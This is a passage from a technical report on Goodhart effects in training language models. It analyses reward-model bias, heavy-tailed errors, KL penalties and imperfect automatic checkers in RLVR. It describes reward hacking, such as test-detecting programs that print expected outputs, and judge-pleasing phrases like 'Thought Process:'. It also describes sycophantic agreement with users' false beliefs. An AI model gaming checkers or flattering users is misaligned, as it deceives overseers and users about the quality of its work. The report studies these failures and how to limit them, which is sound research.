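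During that run, the correlation between the proxy reward and correctness stayed near zero and was often negative. This fits the covariance result, since training on a reward unrelated to correctness should not be expected to improve correctness. The logged KL divergence was only about 0.007 at step 45. If this were the divergence between whole responses, accuracy could have moved at most about 6 percentage points from its starting value. The figure is probably a per-token average, in which case one can't place the run on Gao and colleagues' curves.

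### Whether the trained model wants reward

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward changes a network's parameters and reinforces whatever computation led to it. Contrary to a common description of reinforcement learning, this doesn't imply that the trained network wants reward or tries to get it.

The reweighting result assumes nothing about what the network wants. Its derivation treats a policy as a list of probabilities and uses only the reward and the KL penalty. In the example, best-of-N raises the share of agreeing answers the user receives from 30% to 76% without changing the model's parameters, and therefore without changing anything it might want.

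Turner also criticises the assumption that training finds the policy with the highest reward, and the reply to this criticism is weaker. In Shapira and colleagues' ideal case, the probabilities of the responses to each prompt can vary freely. They say that standard algorithms approximate the optimum for this case when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. But in reinforcement learning, a model learns from the responses it produces. If a response has a probability of one in a billion and an enormous reward, the formula may give it most of the weight, but the model will probably never produce it during training. Some of the reversals that rare responses cause in theory may therefore never happen in practice.

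The result also does not determine what the model will do on prompts outside its training. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to agree in one situation affects its behaviour in others. The model might have learned to defer to the user's opinion, or to say whatever a rater would like to hear. Both rules can produce the same answers to the false-belief prompts. But if a user wrongly says that their work is full of mistakes, a model following the first rule will agree, while one following the second may offer reassurance. We can't use the covariance formula to predict which rule training will produce, because it describes only how probable each answer becomes.

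## When the true objective rises, stalls or falls

Stronger optimisation always raises the average signal, but the true value may rise, level off or fall. The outcome depends on how large the bias is, how often extreme errors occur, how the bias relates to the true value, what the signal omits and which policies training can reach.

### Biases that do no harm

In the example of the false belief, an agreeing answer is truly worth 0.6 less than a correcting one. The bias of 0.8 reverses their order, but a bias below 0.6 would not. Suppose the bias is 0.5, so that agreeing scores 0.9 and correcting scores 1.0. Training at β = 10 then lowers agreement from 30% to 14%. Without any bias, agreement would have fallen to 0.1%, so the bias slows the improvement but does not reverse it. Stronger pressure makes up for most of this, and at β = 50 agreement is down to 0.3%. (For an automatic checker with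 the same error rates on every answer, the order flips when Youden's index J falls below zero.)

This extends to any number of answers to a prompt. If a truly better answer never gets a lower signal than a worse one, the covariance between signal and true value can't be negative under any policy, so exact training with a KL penalty never lowers the average true value. For instance, a bias that halves every value has the same effect as halving β.

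Another harmless bias, for tasks with several steps, is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′, where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In the discounted sum of these bonuses, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If the final potential is zero, the total bonus depends only on the starting state, so it favours no policy over another.

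For example, a robot may gain a point for each metre it moves towards a door and lose a point for each metre it moves away. Every route to the door then earns the same bonus. If the trainer leaves out the penalty, the robot can collect points by walking back and forth.

A bias also does no harm if it affects only answers the policy never gives. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice these are answers too rare to appear in training. More of them appear with longer training or a larger N in best-of-N.

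### How often extreme errors occur

Extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution, which has a light tail. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, where the chance of exceeding x shrinks like a power of 1/x. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study selection by a signal equal to the true value plus an error, mostly assuming the error is independent of that value.

Suppose the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error averages 1/6. The table compares an exponential error with a power-law error whose chance of exceeding x is (0.1/x)^2.5 for x above 0.1.

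| Share of options selected by signal | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 11% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Top 1 in 730 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 113,000 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The columns differ because the error distribution determines how much more likely a perfect option is to pass the threshold than a worthless one. To pass a threshold of 11, the perfect option needs an error of at least 10 and the worthless one needs at least 11. Under the exponential distribution, the perfect option is 403 times as likely to pass, and this ratio is the same at every threshold above 1, so the average true value levels off. Under the power law, the ratio falls from 5.7 at a threshold of 2 to 1.27 at a threshold of 11, so very strict selection is almost random with respect to the true value. With a normal error, the ratio and the average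 true value both keep growing as the threshold rises.

If the true value can also be extreme, the outcome depends on whether the true value or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, the signal tracks the true value almost perfectly among the top options. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation between the signal and the true value among those options becomes negative or approaches zero from below.

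They also offer a rule of thumb for how strictly a trainer can safely select when errors are heavy-tailed, based on the correlation between the signal and the true value. At a correlation of 0.99, the trainer should select no fewer than the top 14%. In the power-law example above, the correlation is 0.89, so the rule puts the limit at the top 52%, but the true value peaks when the trainer selects about the top 11%. At best, the rule gives the right order of magnitude.

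The outcome can be much worse if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a heavier tail where the true value is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value falls without limit. They also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how far past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true scores correlate at 0.8. The version with the best measured score has a true score of 986, while the best available true score is 56,539. They do not present this toy model as evidence about real recommenders.

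### Why a KL limit may not help

Threshold selection is a crude model of RLHF because it leaves out the KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this penalty protects the true value when V and b are independent under the base policy and the tails are light. Reweighting by e^(βV) × e^(βb) then keeps V and b independent, so the true values have the same distribution as if the trainer had optimised V alone.

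The argument requires the average of e^(βb) to be finite. With a heavy upper tail it is infinite for every positive β, and the penalised objective has no maximum. (With the exponential error in the table, it is finite only for β below 6. Kwa and colleagues' theorem for light tails therefore needs a stronger condition than a tail that is merely not heavy.)

With a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average signal enormously while staying close to the base policy. Suppose the signal exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Consider two ways to change the policy:

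| Responses made more common | Share before | Share after | Rise in average signal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal above 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Signal above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | about 1.5 | 0.0017 |

If the signal were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.0017 would allow a rise of only about 0.05. The second policy behaves like the base policy 99.99% of the time, so if its extreme signals come from errors, its true value barely changes. Moving to still rarer responses can make the signal arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, where the signal rises very high but the true value is no better than the base policy's.

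This result proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because a response that occurs once in a trillion will probably never appear in a training run. Kwa and colleagues expect that under a fixed penalty, training is more likely to move far from the base policy, perhaps with a gain in true value. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the extreme case, though capping a reward can itself misrepresent what the trainer wants.

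### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is a much stronger assumption than zero average error at every true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every true value and has no heavy tail. But when the selection threshold is very high, almost every option that passes has a true value between −1 and 1 and a large error, so the average true value of the selected options cannot grow without limit. They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better options in that range pass the threshold more often. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 at every true value, the average would keep rising with the threshold.

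Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When V and b are jointly normal with mean zero, the average true value of options whose signal exceeds a high threshold m is roughly

m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, b)) / Var(V + b)

The numerator is the rate, given by the covariance formula, at which weak optimisation changes the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that with light tails the true value keeps rising even when V and b are dependent. But they assume that V varies more than b, which guarantees a positive numerator. If Var(V) = 1, Var(b) = 4 and Cov(V, b) = −1.5, the average true value is about −m/4 and falls as the threshold rises. A light-tailed bias can therefore lower the true value without limit if it varies more than the true value and favours worse answers strongly enough. The bias in the false-belief example meets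 both conditions.

Their other case combines an exponentially distributed true value with a power-law error that tends to be largest where the true value is near zero. The average true value then falls to zero, its minimum. They report that a lighter tail makes it fall faster, which reverses the usual lesson. However, they compare tails at the same threshold, and an error with a lighter tail passes it less often. If the same share of options is selected, the difference disappears in the limit, and the average true value roughly equals that share.

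The two papers El-Mhamdi co-wrote define "strong" differently. In the first, Goodhart's law is strong when further optimisation harms the goal. In the second, it is strong only when the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" whenever the goal stays below its maximum. The power-law column above is strong in the first sense and weak in the second. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a "benign" case, in which the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum.

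### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores for the chat model's texts. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

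Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a stronger method might find higher scores.

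These tests suggest that the catastrophic case is not typical, but they do not show that the reward models are safe to optimise. They measured the scores, not the errors in them, and did not test whether the errors were independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and true value explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. For present reward models, the shape of the tail may therefore matter less than which kinds of response are scored too highly.

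### The angle between signal and objective

The true value can rise and then fall even with only three possible answers and no extreme values. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. For each situation and action, they count how often a policy takes that action in that situation, giving later steps less weight. Multiplying each count by the reward for the action and adding the results gives the policy's average total reward.

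We can plot each policy as a point with these counts as its coordinates. The points fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and policies further in that direction earn more. If we measure the angle between the signal and the true reward within the space the polytope spans, it is zero exactly when the two rank all policies in the same order.

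For a single prompt, the coordinates are just the probabilities of the answers. Suppose the assistant can also give a useless answer, with a true value and signal of 0, and that the base policy gives all three answers equally often. The policies fill a triangle. Steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the signal fastest, takes this path:

| | Useless | Correcting | Agreeing | Average signal | Average true value |
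|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| At the edge of the triangle | 0% | 45% | 55% | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.40 |

The angle between the signal and the true value is about 46°. Whenever this angle is below 90°, optimising the signal from a point inside the polytope raises both at first. In this example, the early gains come mostly from removing useless answers. Once those are gone, at the edge of the polytope, the signal can rise further only by replacing corrections with agreement. Training with a KL penalty follows a smoother path, on which the true value peaks at about 0.61 and then falls. With only the two original answers, the angle would be either 0° or 180°, so the true value could not rise and then fall during training.

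In larger problems the path may meet several sides and turn at each. A turn is more likely to lower the true reward when the original angle is large. The signal also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. If the trainer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the gain in signal per unit of distance falls below

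sin θ × length of the signal's direction vector

Past this point, at least one possible true reward within the allowed angle would fall. In the triangle, the gain is 0.91 on the first stretch and 0.14 on the second. With θ = 46°, the limit is 0.65, so training stops at the edge, where the path's true value is highest. A trainer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 5° would use a limit of 0.08 and let training continue until the assistant always agreed.

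Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. They made imperfect rewards by mixing the true reward with another, randomly chosen one. The true reward declined under strong optimisation in 19.3% of experiments. These experiments used artificial pairs of rewards, so real feedback may produce declines more or less often. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would still rise.

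The economist George Baker had used a similar measure in a 2002 paper on incentive contracts. He assessed the distortion in a performance metric by the cosine of the angle between two vectors: the effects of an employee's actions on the metric and their effects on the employer's goal. The lower the cosine, the less an employer should tie pay to the metric.

### What the signal leaves out

A signal may accurately measure some of what the trainer wants and ignore the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where several valuable attributes compete for limited resources and the signal depends on only some of the attributes. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources left in it could still raise the signal if moved to an attribute the signal depends on. In this report's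 notation, b is negative for behaviour that devotes resources to an omitted attribute.

Their example is a content recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The signal includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and that no attribute can go below zero.

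| | Each attribute in the signal | Each omitted attribute | Signal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because revenue and engagement quality were being neglected. Later it takes too much from the other two attributes.

This decline occurs when an attribute becomes less valuable, or takes more resources to increase, as there is more of it. Omitting attributes isn't enough to cause it. If the constraint limited the plain sum of the attributes to 20, moving resources from one attribute to another would leave the true value at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions of this kind under which optimisation eventually drives the true value below any chosen level, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If omitted attributes can't fall below a tolerable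 level, the harm is limited.

The result also depends on the optimiser being able to reduce the omitted attributes. If it must keep them at their starting levels, and the signal correctly measures the value of the remaining attributes, every gain in signal is an equal gain in true value. But the designer would then need to protect every omitted attribute, and nobody may have thought of some of them.

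### Signals that are safe for every policy

One might want a signal that can never mislead, whatever path training takes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not counting ties.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but the signal counts only the attic and the bedroom. If each policy always cleans the same rooms, no policy has a higher signal than one with a higher true value. This changes if the signal counts only the attic, because cleaning the attic then has a higher signal than cleaning the other two rooms, but half the true value. The signal that counts the attic and the bedroom also fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise has an average signal of 0.5 and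 an average true value of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen has a signal of 0 and a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that allowing random policies causes this problem in general. Over all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because, if two rewards point in directions that are neither the same nor opposite, some small step from any point inside the polytope raises one and lowers the other. If they point in opposite directions, every step that raises one lowers the other.

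The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a small region, such as the policies that are nearly optimal for the signal or those that are nearly deterministic. It also applies to the policies within a fixed KL divergence of a base policy that gives every response some probability, because these include a small region around the base policy. A KL limit can reduce the damage from a wrong ranking, but it can't make a signal that differs from the true objective unhackable.

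Skalse and colleagues show that, with a finite set of policies, any true reward has a signal that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, yet never ranks two policies in the opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out a missing condition, that the policies must not all lie on one line in the space of counts. If an assistant can give only two answers, its policies all lie on one line, so every non-constant signal ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

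A trainer who chooses between a few finished models has a finite set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers a set of two, a reference policy and the policy optimal for the current signal. For this set, the signal is unhackable if it only avoids ranking the policy that is worse on the true objective above the other.

A signal can be hackable even if training on it never lowers the true value. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 0.4 and 1, and signals of 0, 0.6 and 1. The signal ranks the answers correctly, so exact training with a KL penalty never lowers the true value. The signal is still hackable because it ranks some policies in the wrong order. Always giving the middle answer has a signal of 0.6 and a true value of 0.4, while choosing equally between the best and the worst answer scores 0.5 on both. The theorem shows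 that such a pair exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that it also counts valuable behaviour with a low signal that training would be unlikely to find anyway.

### Low average error is not enough

Because rare responses with very high scores can dominate under strong pressure, a low average error on the base policy's responses may say little about the policy after optimisation. Gans makes this point with a two-point example. Here is a version with invented numbers:

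| | Ordinary answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency under the base policy | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| True value | 1 | 0 |
| Score from the reward model | 1 | 2 |

The average error is only 0.002, but training at β = 10 raises the rare answer's share to 96% and lowers the average true value from 0.999 to 0.04. The average error is weighted by how often the base policy gives each answer, and training changes how often each answer is given.

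Fluri and colleagues proved a more general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low enough average error guarantees a small loss after optimisation, but how low depends on the data distribution. For any fixed level of error, the loss can still be large under some realistic data distributions. A KL penalty does not generally remove the problem.

A trainer can limit the loss by limiting how much optimisation changes the probability of each response. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as before, so if the signal's average absolute error was δ, it becomes at most Nδ. Best-of-N also never lowers the average signal. These two facts together limit the fall in the average true value to (N + 1)δ. With N = 10 and δ = 0.002, the fall is at most 0.022. With N = 1,000, the bound is about 2, which is too large to be useful in this example, and the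 rare answer wins 63% of the time.

### Conditions and outcomes

| Condition | Further assumptions | True value as optimisation pressure rises |
|---|---|---|
| The signal never ranks a worse answer above a better one | Exact training with a KL penalty | Never falls |
| Error normal and independent of the true value | True value also normal | Keeps rising |
| Error exponential and independent | True value bounded, selection by a threshold | Rises, then levels off |
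| Error follows a power law and is independent | True value bounded, selection by a threshold | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Bias strongly favours worse answers, Cov(V, b) < −Var(V) | V and b jointly normal | Falls from the start |
| Angle between signal and true reward above 0° but below 90° | Steepest ascent from inside the polytope | Rises at first, then may fall |
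| Signal omits attributes that compete for resources | Diminishing returns or rising costs, and an omitted attribute that can fall far enough | Eventually falls below any chosen level |
| Signal ranks some policies differently from the true reward | All policies available, neither reward constant | Can fall, depending on the path training takes |
| Low average error on the base policy's responses | Some rare response has a large error | Can fall sharply, but by at most (N + 1)δ under best-of-N |

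## Automatic checkers that make mistakes

Reinforcement learning that uses an automatic checker instead of a reward model is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is now a standard way to improve how language models reason about mathematics and code. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the checker gives a reward of 1 to each response that passes and 0 to each that fails. The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then computes an advantage for each response:

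advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The optimiser makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses pass, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

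A program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2", and unit tests may accept a program that fails on an untested input. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one comparison on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

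### Why J scales the learning signal

Suppose that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. It accepts right answers at some rate a and wrong ones at a lower rate f, so J = a − f. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then, as with labels that flip at random,

average reward of an answer = f + J × c

If a share q of the policy's answers are right, the average is f + Jq. Subtracting this average leaves J(1 − q) for a right answer and −Jq for a wrong one. The false acceptances in f cancel out, just as the generous rater's half point did, and the gap between right and wrong answers is J. With a perfect checker the gap would be 1, so J is the fraction of the signal that remains after the checker's errors.

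Under a KL penalty, each answer's weight is e^(β(f + Jc)), so a checker with index J at tilt strength β produces the same policy as a perfect checker at strength βJ. If the base policy is right half the time and β is 5, a perfect checker raises accuracy to 99%, while one with J = 0.3 raises it to 82%. Longer training doesn't close this gap, because the optimal policy under that penalty is only 82% accurate.

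GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the gap becomes J/σ. This changes how fast the policy learns, but not the direction.

### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the share p of wrong answers to a prompt. In its simplest form, for small steps and no KL penalty, it is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

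where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, p only drifts at random, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Learning is slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and a policy that never produces a right answer can't start.

Rad and colleagues conclude that checker errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is above zero. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps with a checker at J = 0.5 as with a perfect one. That is roughly correct while about half the answers are right, but the delay grows later. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks as mistakes become rare, and dividing by it makes the remaining mistakes count for more. A checker that rejects some right answers keeps σ from shrinking. According to the equation, cutting the model's error rate by a factor of ten, once it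 is already small, then multiplies the total number of steps by ten, compared with about three for a perfect checker.

To test the theory, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit-test verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems with the correct verdicts.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved at the first attempt |
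|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly fast, since the equation gives a slow decline for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically scored zero, making the real J lower than the one they had set.

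Rad and colleagues did not test whether all positive values of J eventually lead to the same accuracy. They stopped training after two passes through the data, when accuracy still ranged from 14.6% to 20.8% across those values, and they say they are agnostic about the eventual result.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ, probably because of the division by σ. When the model gets a prompt right 13% of the time and each group has eight responses, a checker that makes only false rejections passes few responses, so each one that passes gets a large advantage. The average gap between right and wrong answers after normalisation is then about 0.75. With a checker that makes only false acceptances, most responses pass and the gap is about 0.60. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their rates for late training, but those rates imply that the checker that never rejects a right answer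 should do better, and it did worse here.

### Half the verdicts wrong and a score of 0.78

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report even greater tolerance of checker errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 others. In one set of runs they varied the rates of false rejection and false acceptance separately. The best score during training was 0.892 when both rates were 5% and 0.781 when both were 50%, even though J is zero at 50% and the theory therefore predicts no learning.

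Much of the apparent contradiction comes from how they measured the score. The model scored 0.487 before training, so 0.781 is a gain of 0.29. The 0.781 is also the highest of many evaluations during a run, and a score that drifts up and down will have a high peak even if it ends where it began. All these runs used the same random seed. In a related experiment with four seeds, the average peak at 50% errors was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

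The researchers also left part of the reward accurate when they corrupted the test results. A response without a properly marked block of code still scored −0.25, so even when the test results were useless on average, the model could learn to finish its answer and format the code correctly. Many early responses ran out of space before doing so. Plesner and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from formatting rather than better programming, but the penalty means that the reward as a whole was not at J = 0.

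Their evidence is stronger for lower error rates. In the experiment with several seeds, they flipped the test results of a whole group at once. Averaged over two fixed points late in training, the score was within 1 percentage point of the error-free runs at error rates up to 20%, and about 2 points below them at 30%. The confidence intervals include larger losses. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

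Flipping a whole group is a mild form of error. Reversing every verdict in the group changes the sign of every advantage, so the policy takes a step in exactly the wrong direction, but at an error rate of 20% there are four correct steps to outweigh each wrong one. When the researchers flipped the results of individual responses at a rate of 10%, the peak was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate. J was 0.8 in both cases, which suggests that J doesn't fully determine the result even for random errors, though there were only two seeds for the individual flips.

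Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores given by the judge kept rising. Random flips in 40% of groups did less damage than the smaller judge, with an average peak of 0.817. Each judge had only one run, and the researchers did not identify what, if anything, the policy had learned to exploit. But a judge's errors depend on the content of the response, so a policy can learn to produce responses that the judge wrongly passes.

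### How an exploit defeats a good J

In the experiments with random flips, the checker was equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts one kind of wrong answer, such as a program that detects the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The base policy is right 50% of the time and produces this exploit 1% of the time. The checker then accepts 11.8% of all wrong answers, so J is 0.9 − 0.118, or about 0.78.

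A trainer who knew only this J would expect accuracy to rise towards 100% with enough optimisation pressure. The exponential weights give a different result:

| Tilt strength β | Right | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Answers accepted | J for this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 89% | 0.22 |
| 6.6 | 96% | 0.5% | 4% | 90% | 0 |
| 20 | 87% | under 0.1% | 13% | 91% | −0.10 |
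| 39 | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 60 | 11% | under 0.1% | 89% | 99% | −0.10 |

An exploit has a signal of 1.0 and a right answer has a signal of 0.9, so the odds of an exploit against a right answer grow by a factor of e^(0.1β). The odds start at 1 to 50 and become even at β = 10 × ln 50, or about 39.

The threshold at J = 0 still holds, but J changes during training. By the covariance formula, the share q of right answers changes with β at the rate q(1 − q)J, where J is the index for the policy's current answers. Training first removes ordinary wrong answers, which the checker mostly catches. The remaining wrong answers are mostly exploits, so the checker's false acceptance rate rises towards 100%. Accuracy peaks at β = 6.6, where J reaches zero. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that vary over time, but kept them fixed in their experiments.

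The false rejections matter as much as the exploit. If the checker accepted every right answer, right answers and exploits would receive the same signal, the ratio of right answers to exploits would stay at 50 to 1, and exploits would never exceed 2% of answers. A rarer exploit takes over later. If the base policy produced it once in a million answers, the crossover would come at a β of about 131. But Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues both trained without a KL penalty, as many others do, which leaves only the length of the run to limit the optimisation pressure.

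### Experiments with errors a policy can learn

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect checker.

In one experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, the checker also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy was 0.6%.

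Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether responses that show it are truly better or worse than average. A common behaviour leads to collapse if it accompanies wrong answers. If it accompanies right answers, it usually leads to a plateau, because the policy soon passes every time and has nothing more to learn from. The exponential weights alone don't explain the near-total collapse, since a right answer without the word "python" received the same reward as a wrong answer with it. The single habit of writing "python" was probably easier to learn than arithmetic, and it was rewarded on every prompt.

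Two more of their results show that a checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how well models learn. A checker that accepted wrong answers close to the true sum caused a plateau. When they halved the range of accepted errors by allowing only those on one side of the true sum, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but the models ended up worse, apparently because it pushed them towards systematic over- or underestimates. Another checker rejected every response that a language detector classed as English. It rejected nearly all right answers at first, so J was close to zero. But one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to repeat words, which made the detector misclassify its responses, and both then learned the arithmetic.

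### What 58 studies agree on

Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from a wider range of studies, published up to September 2026. Random errors mostly slow learning. False acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger cause training to plateau or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Persistent errors that the policy can't turn into reward do limited or gradual damage. For instance, incomplete tests for one set of programming problems raised the reward in training but left accuracy on other problems unchanged.

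Policies trained against automatic checkers also find exploits that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to reward phrases that typically begin a chain of reasoning, and a policy trained against it came to output just the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Programs that match answers usually err by rejecting correct ones, while language models that judge answers usually err by accepting wrong ones. Replacing a strict program with a more flexible judge may therefore swap false rejections for false acceptances, which is dangerous if the policy can trigger them. Most published error rates come from a fixed set of answers, but a checker's error rate can change with the model being checked. When researchers measured one checker against increasingly strong models,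 the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%.

The evidence has large gaps. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Tolerance of random errors varies by model. A Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. J was 0.4 at that error rate, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for long tasks in which an AI agent uses tools, and no general theory for errors that depend on the response.

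### When random rewards seem to work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known apparent counterexample to the threshold at J = 0. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. But Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and that the gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

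Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something else in the training. In *Spurious Rewards*, the proposed cause is clipping. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by a set proportion in one update, say 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the limit never blocks its increase, only its decrease. A rare token can hit the limit in both directions. Under random rewards, pushes up and down are equally common, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more so. This strengthens whatever the model already does most, and Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, a habit that goes with right answers. (Rad and colleagues' equation omits the effect because it disappears when the steps are small.)

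*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated calculations that Qwen can't have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards led to rapid collapse, as expected from the sign of J.

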